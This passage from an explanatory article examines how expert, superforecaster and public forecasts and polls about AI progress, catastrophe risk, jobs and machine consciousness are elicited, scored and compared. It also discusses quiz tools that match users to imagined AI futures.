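| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
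| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The last column weights the two scores by 70% and 30%. Reporting one's true belief gives the lowest expected score, whether that belief is 70% or any other probability. A prize for being on the right side of 50% would not have this property, because a forecaster who believed 70% could say 100% without reducing their chance of winning. The institute has since published a rescaled version, the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that the index runs from 0 to 100%, with coin-flip guessing at 50% and perfect foresight at 100%. The rescaling does not change the rankings.

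None of this works for extinction by 2100. The forecasts can't be scored until then, when most of the forecasters will be dead, and if extinction happens nobody will be left to collect a prize. Even if humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% would score 0.000014 and a forecast of 3% would score 0.0009, both nearly perfect. If 3% were the right figure for some class of events, it would take roughly 700 separate questions of that kind before the better forecaster's lead stood out clearly from luck.

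*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper Tetlock and colleagues wrote before the tournament, proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organisers reward forecasters for how closely they predict the answers of another group of capable forecasters. If the experts' median turns out to be 3%, someone who predicted 4% earns more than someone who predicted 10%, and the organisers can pay out within weeks. The idea is that when two groups cannot talk to each other and both want the truth, a forecaster's best guess at the other group's answer is their own best guess at the truth.

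The tournament used this method for its long-range questions, and the results show a weakness in it. A superforecaster who has listened to AI specialists for weeks can correctly predict that they will say 3% and still believe 0.4%. The method rewards understanding the other side, which is somewhat useful, but it does nothing to make the superforecaster's own estimate more careful. Two groups that share a mistaken assumption would also predict each other's answers very well.

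### How the short-range questions turned out

The tournament's designers included questions for 2024 and 2030 partly to see whether people who forecast well in the short run hold particular views about the long run. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how each group did. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

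| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts came closer on all four. If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50%. The four tests are not independent, because improvements in the same large language models contributed to all four results. One mistaken view about those models would be enough to get all of them wrong.

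Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. AI moved faster than either group expected and climate technology moved more slowly, so the experts' better result on AI may owe as much to optimism about their own field as to insight.

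Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed either that nothing would change or that the existing trend would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those. Combining forecasts helped more than expertise did. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

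The institute then compared each person's accuracy about 2024 with their estimates of risk by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy on the short-term questions therefore doesn't yet help settle the argument about risk, though 38 questions over two or three years are limited evidence for ranking people. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

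### Very small probabilities

Estimates of 0.38% and 3% are meaningful only if people can tell such numbers apart. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's post about its plans after the tournament, gives a reason to doubt that they can. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but they give it far too much weight when asked to think about it. Asking the question therefore changes the quantity that the researcher wants to measure.

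The Forecasting Research Institute ran the experiment on answer formats that Grace and colleagues cite, using college graduates from the general public. People who gave the chance that AI would cause human extinction as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others gave odds, in the form "1 in X", and saw the odds of some other rare events for comparison. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, though the changes to the question gave them no information about AI.

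Asking for percentages probably raises answers, because people like whole numbers and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1. Odds make it easy to write 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The examples also lower answers, since people who have just seen the odds of a freak accident tend to answer on that scale. The test changed the format and the examples together, so it does not show how much each contributed. It also does not show which median is closer to what the graduates believed, and many of them probably had no settled belief.

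The tournament's participants had months to think and were used to working with numbers, so the way a question was asked probably influenced them less than it did the public. But the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts looks small compared with an effect of this size. Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave a median of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment. That question also asked for a percentage and gave no examples of rare events.

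### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most of the tournament's questions concerned other threats, and its forecasters stopped updating in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's new approach, which is to ask a fixed group of people new questions about AI roughly every month for three years. The panel, LEAP, includes leading computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. For comparison, the institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers each time, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

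Where possible, the questions have answers that somebody can look up later, such as the best score on a named test or the number of gigawatts of data centres in operation. This is harder for the big questions about AI. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by 2030 and needed a way to decide which one had come true, so it asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which was a mistake because the answer was a predicted share of panellists rather than a probability.

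The share of panellists expected to pick "rapid" in 2030 is different from the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's verdict. One panellist might be sure that 23 of every 100 colleagues will pick "rapid" and that most of the others will pick "moderate", which gives "rapid" almost no chance of being the verdict. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will pick "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%. News sites repeated the institute's error of treating the share as a probability, among them Aigazine in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

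The Wave 8 survey of April and May 2026 improved the question about artificial general intelligence by asking panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that it exists. The definition required an AI that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave this an 80% probability and, if it happened, expected it around 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

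The 2050 date assumes that the event happens. For a person with the median expert's figures, the overall chance is 80% × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 80% × 75% = 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

### What the panel has got wrong so far

The panel has existed for little more than a year, and most of its questions are still open. Its early results point the same way as the tournament's.

In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030 within weeks. A reader of the post added that the score came from a set of only 15 problems, of which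 GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore equivalent to solving about two. The experts were wrong, but with so few problems, each extra solution raises the score by almost seven points, so a small improvement can look like a large one.

In August and September 2025 the panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The experts put it at 20% by 2030, according to Aigazine, and 60% by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution just under a year after the survey closed. A forecast of 20% for something that happens scores 0.64. This result alone would be weak evidence about the panel, but it is stronger when combined with the coding test and the four misses from the tournament.

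The Wave 8 panel expected slower progress on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure is the time a human expert would need for software tasks that a model completes with 80% success. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median, with nearly eight months left in the year for models to pass the other two.

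### What the panel expects from rapid progress

In later waves, panelists forecast what would happen if AI progress by 2030 were slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of Wave 9, which ran in May and June 2026. It uses the tournament's definition of catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

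| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than twelve times the slow one.

With no assumption about progress, the experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, as cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These figures allow a rough consistency check. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the 2030 estimate would imply about a 24% probability of rapid progress, given estimates of 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress. The 2050 estimate would imply about 25%, given 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. The close match suggests that the experts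 were not picking numbers at random, though the check is rough because the panel's scenarios include a middle one and because the medians come from different people.

Panellists gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. The median probability of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, but they gave the highest probability of a disaster on this smaller scale. They doubt that such a disaster would lead to the death of a large part of humanity.

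According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, MIT researchers used the Delphi method in late 2025 to survey 272 experts, who rated risks anonymously over three rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds. The experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophe here meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. That is a much lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity, so the study does not contradict the panel's 0.3% estimate.

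The institute has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models. Its dashboard, launched in September 2026, combines catastrophe forecasts from several leading systems and updates them continually. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on an evolving set of questions in a July analysis by the institute. Accuracy on questions that resolve within months is no better evidence of accuracy about 2100 for AI systems than it is for human forecasters.

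Wave 10, in June and July 2026, covered AI's possible benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. With rapid progress, the experts expect rich countries' economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, and they give a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. They expect average life satisfaction around the world to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI progresses. Forecasters pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had changed it much.

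### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts found that the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, but it surveyed a different group of researchers each year, which could account for some of the change. In a panel, the same people answer each time, so each person's answers can be compared with their earlier ones.

In Wave 8, the institute repeated an earlier question for the first time. In the summer of 2025 it had asked panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels. The institute asked again nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

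The average level that experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. A person who moves 20 percentage points from one level to the next raises their average by 0.2. The share of experts who thought a "technology of the century", level 8, was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Since these are the same people, the change cannot come from a different sample.

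Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than that. These large moves almost cancelled out, so a pair of averages would have hidden them. In nine months of rapid AI progress, it would be odd for one person in nine to have found good reasons to expect much less from AI, so some of this movement is probably noise from people who cannot reproduce their own earlier answer. Sarma and colleagues see separating real updates from noise as a reason to question the same panel repeatedly. A second repeat would help a great deal here, because real changes of mind should last, unlike noise.

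Asking the same questions repeatedly can also show whether forecasters react too slowly to new evidence. A forecaster who has taken all the available evidence into account should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. One rise in the panel's estimates of AI's effect is not enough to show a problem, but further rises in both 2027 and 2028 would suggest that its members have been underreacting, and a reader could sensibly adjust the panel's forecasts upwards.

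The institute also plans to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions like the coding test and examine their other beliefs. The tournament found no link between accuracy and views on extinction, but it had only 38 resolved questions, and a panel that answers new ones every month should collect far more. However, people who keep answering for three years are probably more interested in AI than those who drop out, and answering monthly questions about it may itself change their views. The panel may therefore become less representative of other experts the longer it runs.

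## The same questions put to the public and to AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel asks experts and the public for numerical answers. Pollsters more often ask people to choose from a list. Pew Research Center gave one such questionnaire to 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 AI experts between August and October. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

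### Who counted as an expert

Nobody keeps a list of AI experts, so Pew made one from the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. These included academic conferences such as NeurIPS, trade events such as the AI Summit New York, and a few conferences on ethics and fairness. The list had 8,377 people living in the United States, and 12% of them completed the survey after confirming that their work or research related to AI. Of these respondents, 74% were men, 50% were Asian, 40% were students, 66% worked at universities and 21% worked at private companies.

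Pew weighted the public's answers to match the US population but left the experts' answers unweighted, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts. This difference matters more than the response rates. Only 3% of the people Pew originally approached for its public panel ended up answering, a lower share than among the experts, but Pew can tell from census data which groups are missing. McClain and colleagues say their expert figures represent only the experts who replied.

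Most of the questions had the same wording for both groups, but the question about how often people interact with AI did not. Pew asked the public how often they themselves interact with it, and asked the experts how often people in the US do. The public's 27% and the experts' 79% for "several times a day" or more are therefore not directly comparable, but they are still informative, as explained below.

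### Where the answers differ

The table gives the share of each group who expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on each area over 20 years. Each respondent saw only half of the areas, so each expert figure comes from about 500 people and has a margin of error of four to five points.

| Area | Experts | Public | Public, "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 17% |
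| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 13% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 22% |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 19% |
| The environment | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% | 16% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 23% |

Some of the gap arises because the public was more often unsure. Leaving out people who were not sure cuts the gap on the environment from 16 points to 9. The gap on how people do their jobs only falls from 50 points to 47, so the two groups do disagree about that.

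The experts were less hopeful than the public on some questions. They were more likely to expect AI to harm elections (61% against 50%). When Pew asked about jobs, a smaller share of experts than of the public expected fewer jobs overall (39% against 64%), but the experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

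### What has changed since 2024

The experts answered in 2024, before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, so their answers may be out of date. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford's yearly review of AI, the AI Index, repeats the expert and public figures that Pew collected in 2024, such as 84% and 44% for medical care. The chapter's date is therefore not evidence that the gap lasted two more years, and nobody has shown that it did.

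Other surveys cited in the index suggest that the two groups also differ over how fast AI will advance. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap*, the index reports that LEAP's experts predicted much faster progress than the public did across 68 forecasts. The public's greater pessimism about AI's effects therefore probably doesn't come from a belief that AI will advance faster than the experts think.

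Pew's newer figures for the public are in McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which reports that 71% of US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up seven points in two years. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries, more people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs than to more. Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, gives the medians across the countries: 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more and 25% were unsure. The median share expecting fewer jobs was 55% in high-income countries and 36% in middle-income ones.

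In the same month Gallup published a poll, also of 37 countries, that seemed to show the opposite. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the countries. On average, 72% of people said they felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must have reported both. Counting curiosity as optimism is also odd, since people are often curious about things they fear. Someone who is curious about AI and expects it to cut jobs would fit both polls' findings.

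### Why the experts are more hopeful

The simplest explanation is that experts know more about AI, but the survey evidence for this is mixed. Among Germans who have heard a lot about AI, 26% are more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those who have heard little or nothing. However, Pew Research Center found that in about half of the 37 countries, people who had heard a lot were more likely to expect job losses, which puts their views further from those of the experts.

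The trend in the United States also fits this explanation poorly. The share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), and the share expecting job losses rose as well.

Knowledge does seem to explain some answers. In 2024, 51% of the experts and 19% of the public thought that AI could already drive people around better than a professional driver, which fits their different forecasts for truck drivers. But the total number of jobs also depends on how many new ones appear, a labour-market question on which machine-learning researchers have no special authority. A net gain in jobs was expected by 19% of experts and 5% of the public.

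Comparing people who use AI with people who don't cannot show how much knowledge affects their answers, because people choose whether to use AI. Cave reports that 68% of daily users in the US were worried about AI, against 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried it. A better test would give a random half of a sample several months of AI access and training, then ask both halves the same questions.

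Self-interest could also explain why experts are more positive than the public. Of the experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. If self-interest were the main cause, experts working for companies should be much more positive than academics. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of company experts and 55% of university experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With only about 210 company experts in the sample, chance could produce a difference almost that large, and the university experts were still 38 points above the public. The two groups differed much more in their confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, with 60% of university experts having little or none, compared with 39% of company experts.

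This is decent evidence against the simple explanation that people praise whatever pays them. It is weaker evidence against a broader version, because academics in a booming field also gain grants, students and status. Researchers who have left the field would make a useful comparison. It would also help to pay people for accuracy, as the forecasting tournament did, on questions that can be settled within a few years, such as how many truck drivers will have jobs in 2030.

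Optimism may also come with working on AI, either because hopeful people choose the field or because building something makes its uses easier to picture than its harms. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. These men and women presumably know similar things about AI, so the difference is the best evidence that something besides knowledge affects their answers. If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still leaving a wide gap between experts and the public.

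Experts' answers by age suggest that people are hopeful about AI before they start working on it. Among experts, 57% of those under 30 and 54% of those aged 45 and over expected a good effect. If years of work on AI made people hopeful, the older group should be more positive. This evidence is weak because the older experts entered a very different field. Surveying students before they choose a subject and again some years later would show whether the hope or the work comes first.

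The groups may also mean different things by the same words. When the experts said that most people interact with AI several times a day, they were probably counting spam filters and recommended videos, while many members of the public may have thought only of chatbots and robots. Similarly, an expert could take "how people do their jobs" to mean how well people work, while a worried employee could take it to mean whether people will have work. The experts' answers suggest that many of them took it the first way: 73% expected a good effect on how people do their jobs and 39% expected fewer jobs, so at least 12% must have expected both.

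Only 17% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make humans more productive, and 45% thought it unlikely. Among the experts, 74% thought it extremely or very likely. Yet most of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and employers usually replace workers with machines because each remaining worker can then produce more. Perhaps many people took the question to be about effort, and thought of colleagues or children who let a chatbot do their work. Interviewers can easily check this by asking people to explain what they had in mind. Pew interviewed 30 of the experts at length, but to understand their views on the issues rather than how they read the questions, and it held no matching interviews with the public. Another check would be to give a random half of each group a definition of "more productive". If the gap between the public and the experts were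 smaller in that half, wording would account for the change.

Differences in background explain a little of the gap. Asian adults made up half of the experts, and they were the most hopeful racial or ethnic group in the public sample, with 31% expecting a positive effect. That is still far below the experts' 56%, though, and the Asian adults Pew interviewed for the public sample were mainly English speakers.

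### Are conference authors an interested sample?

A critic could object that people who publish or speak at AI conferences have already committed themselves to AI, so their optimism is unsurprising. The objection is stronger for speakers at trade events, some of whom go there to sell AI products. Nonresponse may add to the problem. Very few people replied to the first invitations, and Pew rewrote them to be more appealing and to stress the topic, which may have brought in the people who cared about it most.

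The objection applies more strongly to the exact figures than to the existence of a gap. A list with more ethics conferences and fewer trade events would probably have produced a figure other than 56%. But the experts contacted would, as a group, be no more hopeful than the public only if at most about 12% of those who did not reply expected a positive effect, a smaller share than in the public itself.

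The experts also agreed with the public on several questions where people with a stake in AI might be expected to defend it. More than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI (56% of experts and 58% of the public), and more than half had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly (55% and 59%). The experts' optimism is mostly about medicine, work and the economy, where AI's benefits are easiest for its makers to see.

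### The same median and very different means

The gap nearly disappears on the question of when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults on this question in May 2024. Some respondents answered a fixed-probability question.

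| Chance that such a system exists | Researchers, median | Public, median | Researchers, mean | Public, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 2030 | 2059 | 2108 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2050 | 2101 | 2179 |
| 90% | 2100 | 2075 | 2254 | 2282 |

For a 50% chance, the two groups' median dates are identical, but their means are 78 years apart. As with Müller and Bostrom's dates, a few very late answers are enough to cause this. If nine people out of ten say 2050 and the tenth says 2560, the mean is 2101, the same as the researchers'. If the tenth says 3340 instead, the mean is 2179, the same as the public's, and the median is still 2050. The public's answers were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 463 years against the researchers' 207. So the difference between the means mainly reflects more, or more extreme, late dates in the public sample.

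The matching medians should also be read with some caution. People like round numbers, and two groups with somewhat different beliefs could both settle on 2050 because it is the middle of the century.

The format also forced some people to give answers they could not believe. Nobody could choose "never", although in a separate question the median member of the public put the chance of never at 25%. Someone who thinks that cannot name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, but the question required one. The effect is visible in the fixed-year version, where the public's median answer was a 60% chance by 2100, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 2075 for a 90% chance. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, as Grace and colleagues did for AI researchers, and found no significant difference between the groups in the typical date. They did find a difference in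 the chance of "never", which the researchers put at a median of 10%.

A comparison of two groups on a question like this therefore needs at least the middle answer, the spread, and the weight each group puts on "never". The groups agree on the middle answer, but the public puts more weight on "never", a difference that an average of dates would not show.

The public and the researchers agreed about the date but not about what to do. Forty-one percent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, compared with 17% of the researchers.

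The agreement on dates fits both the knowledge explanation and the self-interest explanation. Training in machine learning teaches researchers little about consciousness, so they have no advantage over the public on this question. Their careers also depend less on the answer than on AI's effect on the economy, so self-interest would predict agreement too.

### What a poll of worries measures

In November and December 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic, which builds AI models. Anthropic (2026) published the results as the first Anthropic Public Record. The three most common worries were job loss (64%), people becoming dependent on AI for their thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%).

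The 64% depends on what counts as a worry. Respondents saw a list of 20 harms, flagged those that concerned them personally and rated each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted every rating except the lowest, so the figure combines people who are a little uneasy with people who are very worried. In Pew's 2024 survey, 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about job loss, and adding the "somewhat concerned" raises the figure to 86%. Anthropic's number falls between the two, but the surveys used different scales and cut-offs, so we can't tell from these figures whether worry rose or fell between them.

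How much people worry about a harm doesn't show how likely they think it is, and the same is true of the AI researchers' answers about which scenarios deserve concern. Worry depends partly on whether the harm would reach the person asked, so a retired person may be sure that AI will destroy jobs and not worry about it. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each worried more Americans than AI "going rogue" did. Some people may think a rogue AI impossible, others may think it likely but far off, and many have probably never considered it. The ranking doesn't distinguish these groups, and it gives no probability to compare with the estimates of AI researchers or forecasters. Pew's question about likelihood comes closer to measuring expectations. In 2024, 35% of US adults thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 20% of the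 experts.

Worry about AI doesn't closely match people's experience with it either. About a fifth of those who worried about dependence said losing AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. People who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss than people who never used it (54% against 70%), but people with postgraduate degrees were almost ten points more worried than people who had not gone beyond high school. Anthropic suggests that practice with AI may make it seem less threatening. That is possible, but the heaviest users were mostly early adopters of new technology, who may have been relaxed about AI before they tried it.

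A poll this large is useful for comparing groups. Worry about job loss ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa and was the top fear among both Democrats and Republicans. The poll's size reduces the margin of error to 0.6 points but doesn't reduce other errors, such as any bias from an AI company choosing the 20 harms people could worry about.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people have no view about AI's effect on jobs in 2046 until a pollster asks for one. They then base their answer on whatever comes to mind, such as a headline, a bad experience with a chatbot or the wording of the question. The answer is sincere, but the same person might give a different one a week later.

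Polls show most clearly how many people are unsure about AI when they let people say that they don't know. Pew Research Center writes that opinion on AI "may still be taking shape", because in many countries about a fifth of adults or more were unsure how AI would affect jobs, and in some middle-income countries around four in ten were. In many of the middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, but much of this difference arose because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure.

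When a question doesn't offer "not sure" as an option, people with no opinion still answer. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public gave numerical answers to questions about the inner lives of machines. Their average confidence in those answers was 53%, almost the same as the AI researchers' 52%. So asking people how confident they are does not reliably identify answers they made up on the spot.

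Wording matters more for opinions of this kind, but polls can still show which way opinion leans. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality US surveys that asked about AI in different ways. More people were negative than positive in all five, though the exact percentages varied with the wording. When a middle answer was available, many people chose it, and the share with a positive view fell to as little as 9%.

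The share of US adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. This steady rise also suggests that the answers are not just random. But it could come from millions of people with no firm opinion reading gloomier news, in which case a run of good news could lower the figure just as quickly.

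## Slider quizzes that match answers to a named future

A few recent web tools, including the AI Futures Framework and the Singularity Possibilities Map (both from 2026), show each visitor the ready-made future that best fits their answers. The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes, which researchers built for a study, instead matches people to well-known figures in AI who hold similar views.

### Three tools and their builders

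Rob Ward, an investor who co-founded the consumer brand Quad Lock, built the AI Futures Framework after trying to work out what to believe about AI when investing. Ward wrote the archetypes first, including some Ward does not believe in, and then looked for the "levers" that would lead to each one. The sliders cover AI capability, physical automation, trust, the economy, access to AI, and human questions such as whether people will lose their sense of meaning. In *Why I Built an AI Futures Framework Instead of Writing Another Prediction*, Ward argues that people blur these topics together. For example, rewiring a house and driving a truck are both physical work but very different problems for a machine. Once the tool has matched the answers to an archetype, it also describes what that future would mean for a parent, an investor, a tradesperson or a student.

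The *Singularity Possibilities Map* uses about 20 multiple-choice questions instead of sliders. The questions cover how fast AI advances, whether people can control it and what companies and governments do. The map has 13 families of outcomes that branch into 28 scenarios, from "The Flourishing", in which everyone shares in abundance, to "The Ruin", in which civilisation collapses. It also has short stories about how events would affect someone in the visitor's profession. Its developer, evanevan, announced it in a *Show HN* post on the technology forum Hacker News as a tool for thinking about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

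*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compares the public's views of AI with those of the people who shape it. Its "influencers" are the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential in AI, and their hopes and fears come from the interviews *Time* published with them. Visitors describe AI as they would to a friend, rate their fear and their hope from 0 to 10, and write down what they fear and hope for. They then browse portraits of the influencers and give their own age, gender, ethnicity, education and occupation. For each of ten random pairs of the influencers' hopes and fears, they imagine looking back from ten years in the future and choose the one they wish people had spent money on. The last screen shows their own portrait among those of the influencers.

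### How a match works

Ward's articles on the Framework do not give the rule that turns 14 slider positions into an archetype, so the numbers below only illustrate how a tool could do it. The example uses three sliders that each run from 0 to 100.

| | AI capability | Job losses | Trust in AI | Sum of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 80 | 30 | 60 | |
| Future A | 90 | 20 | 80 | 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 |
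| Future B | 60 | 50 | 50 | 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 |

Future A is nearer, so the tool returns A. If the builder thinks trust matters most and counts that slider twice, the sums become 10 + 10 + 40 = 60 for A and 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 for B, a tie. If the builder counts it three times, B is nearer, at 70 to A's 80, so the tool returns B even though the user's answers haven't changed.

Giving every slider the same weight doesn't avoid the problem, because the builder also decides how many sliders each topic gets. If a quiz has one slider each for office, creative and warehouse jobs, work counts three times as much as a topic with a single slider. Ward had good reason to separate these topics, since doing so makes people think about each one, but it also affects the match.

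The list of futures matters at least as much as the weights, and each list is most detailed on the subjects its builder had thought about most. Ward's *13 Possible AI Futures* has only one future that is mainly about AI that nobody can constrain, "The Uncontrolled Advance". The Map has three versions of "The Escape" and two of "The Alien AI". Someone who expects people to lose control of AI therefore gets one answer from Ward's quiz but could get any of five from the Map. Ward's list also includes "The Arbitrage Window", in which firms that adopt AI early have three to five years to profit before the rest catch up. Ward says this is the future that attracts an investor's attention. The Map, which draws on public debate about AI safety, lists no future with a similar name.

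The Map is a branching quiz, so earlier answers determine which questions come up, and no visitor sees them all. Even with only two options per question, 20 questions would allow about a million sets of answers, which the Map sorts into 28 outcomes. A small change of opinion moves the user a small distance on a slider, but in a branching quiz, someone who barely leans towards yes on an early question follows the same path as someone who is certain, and may never see the questions that would have suited their doubts.

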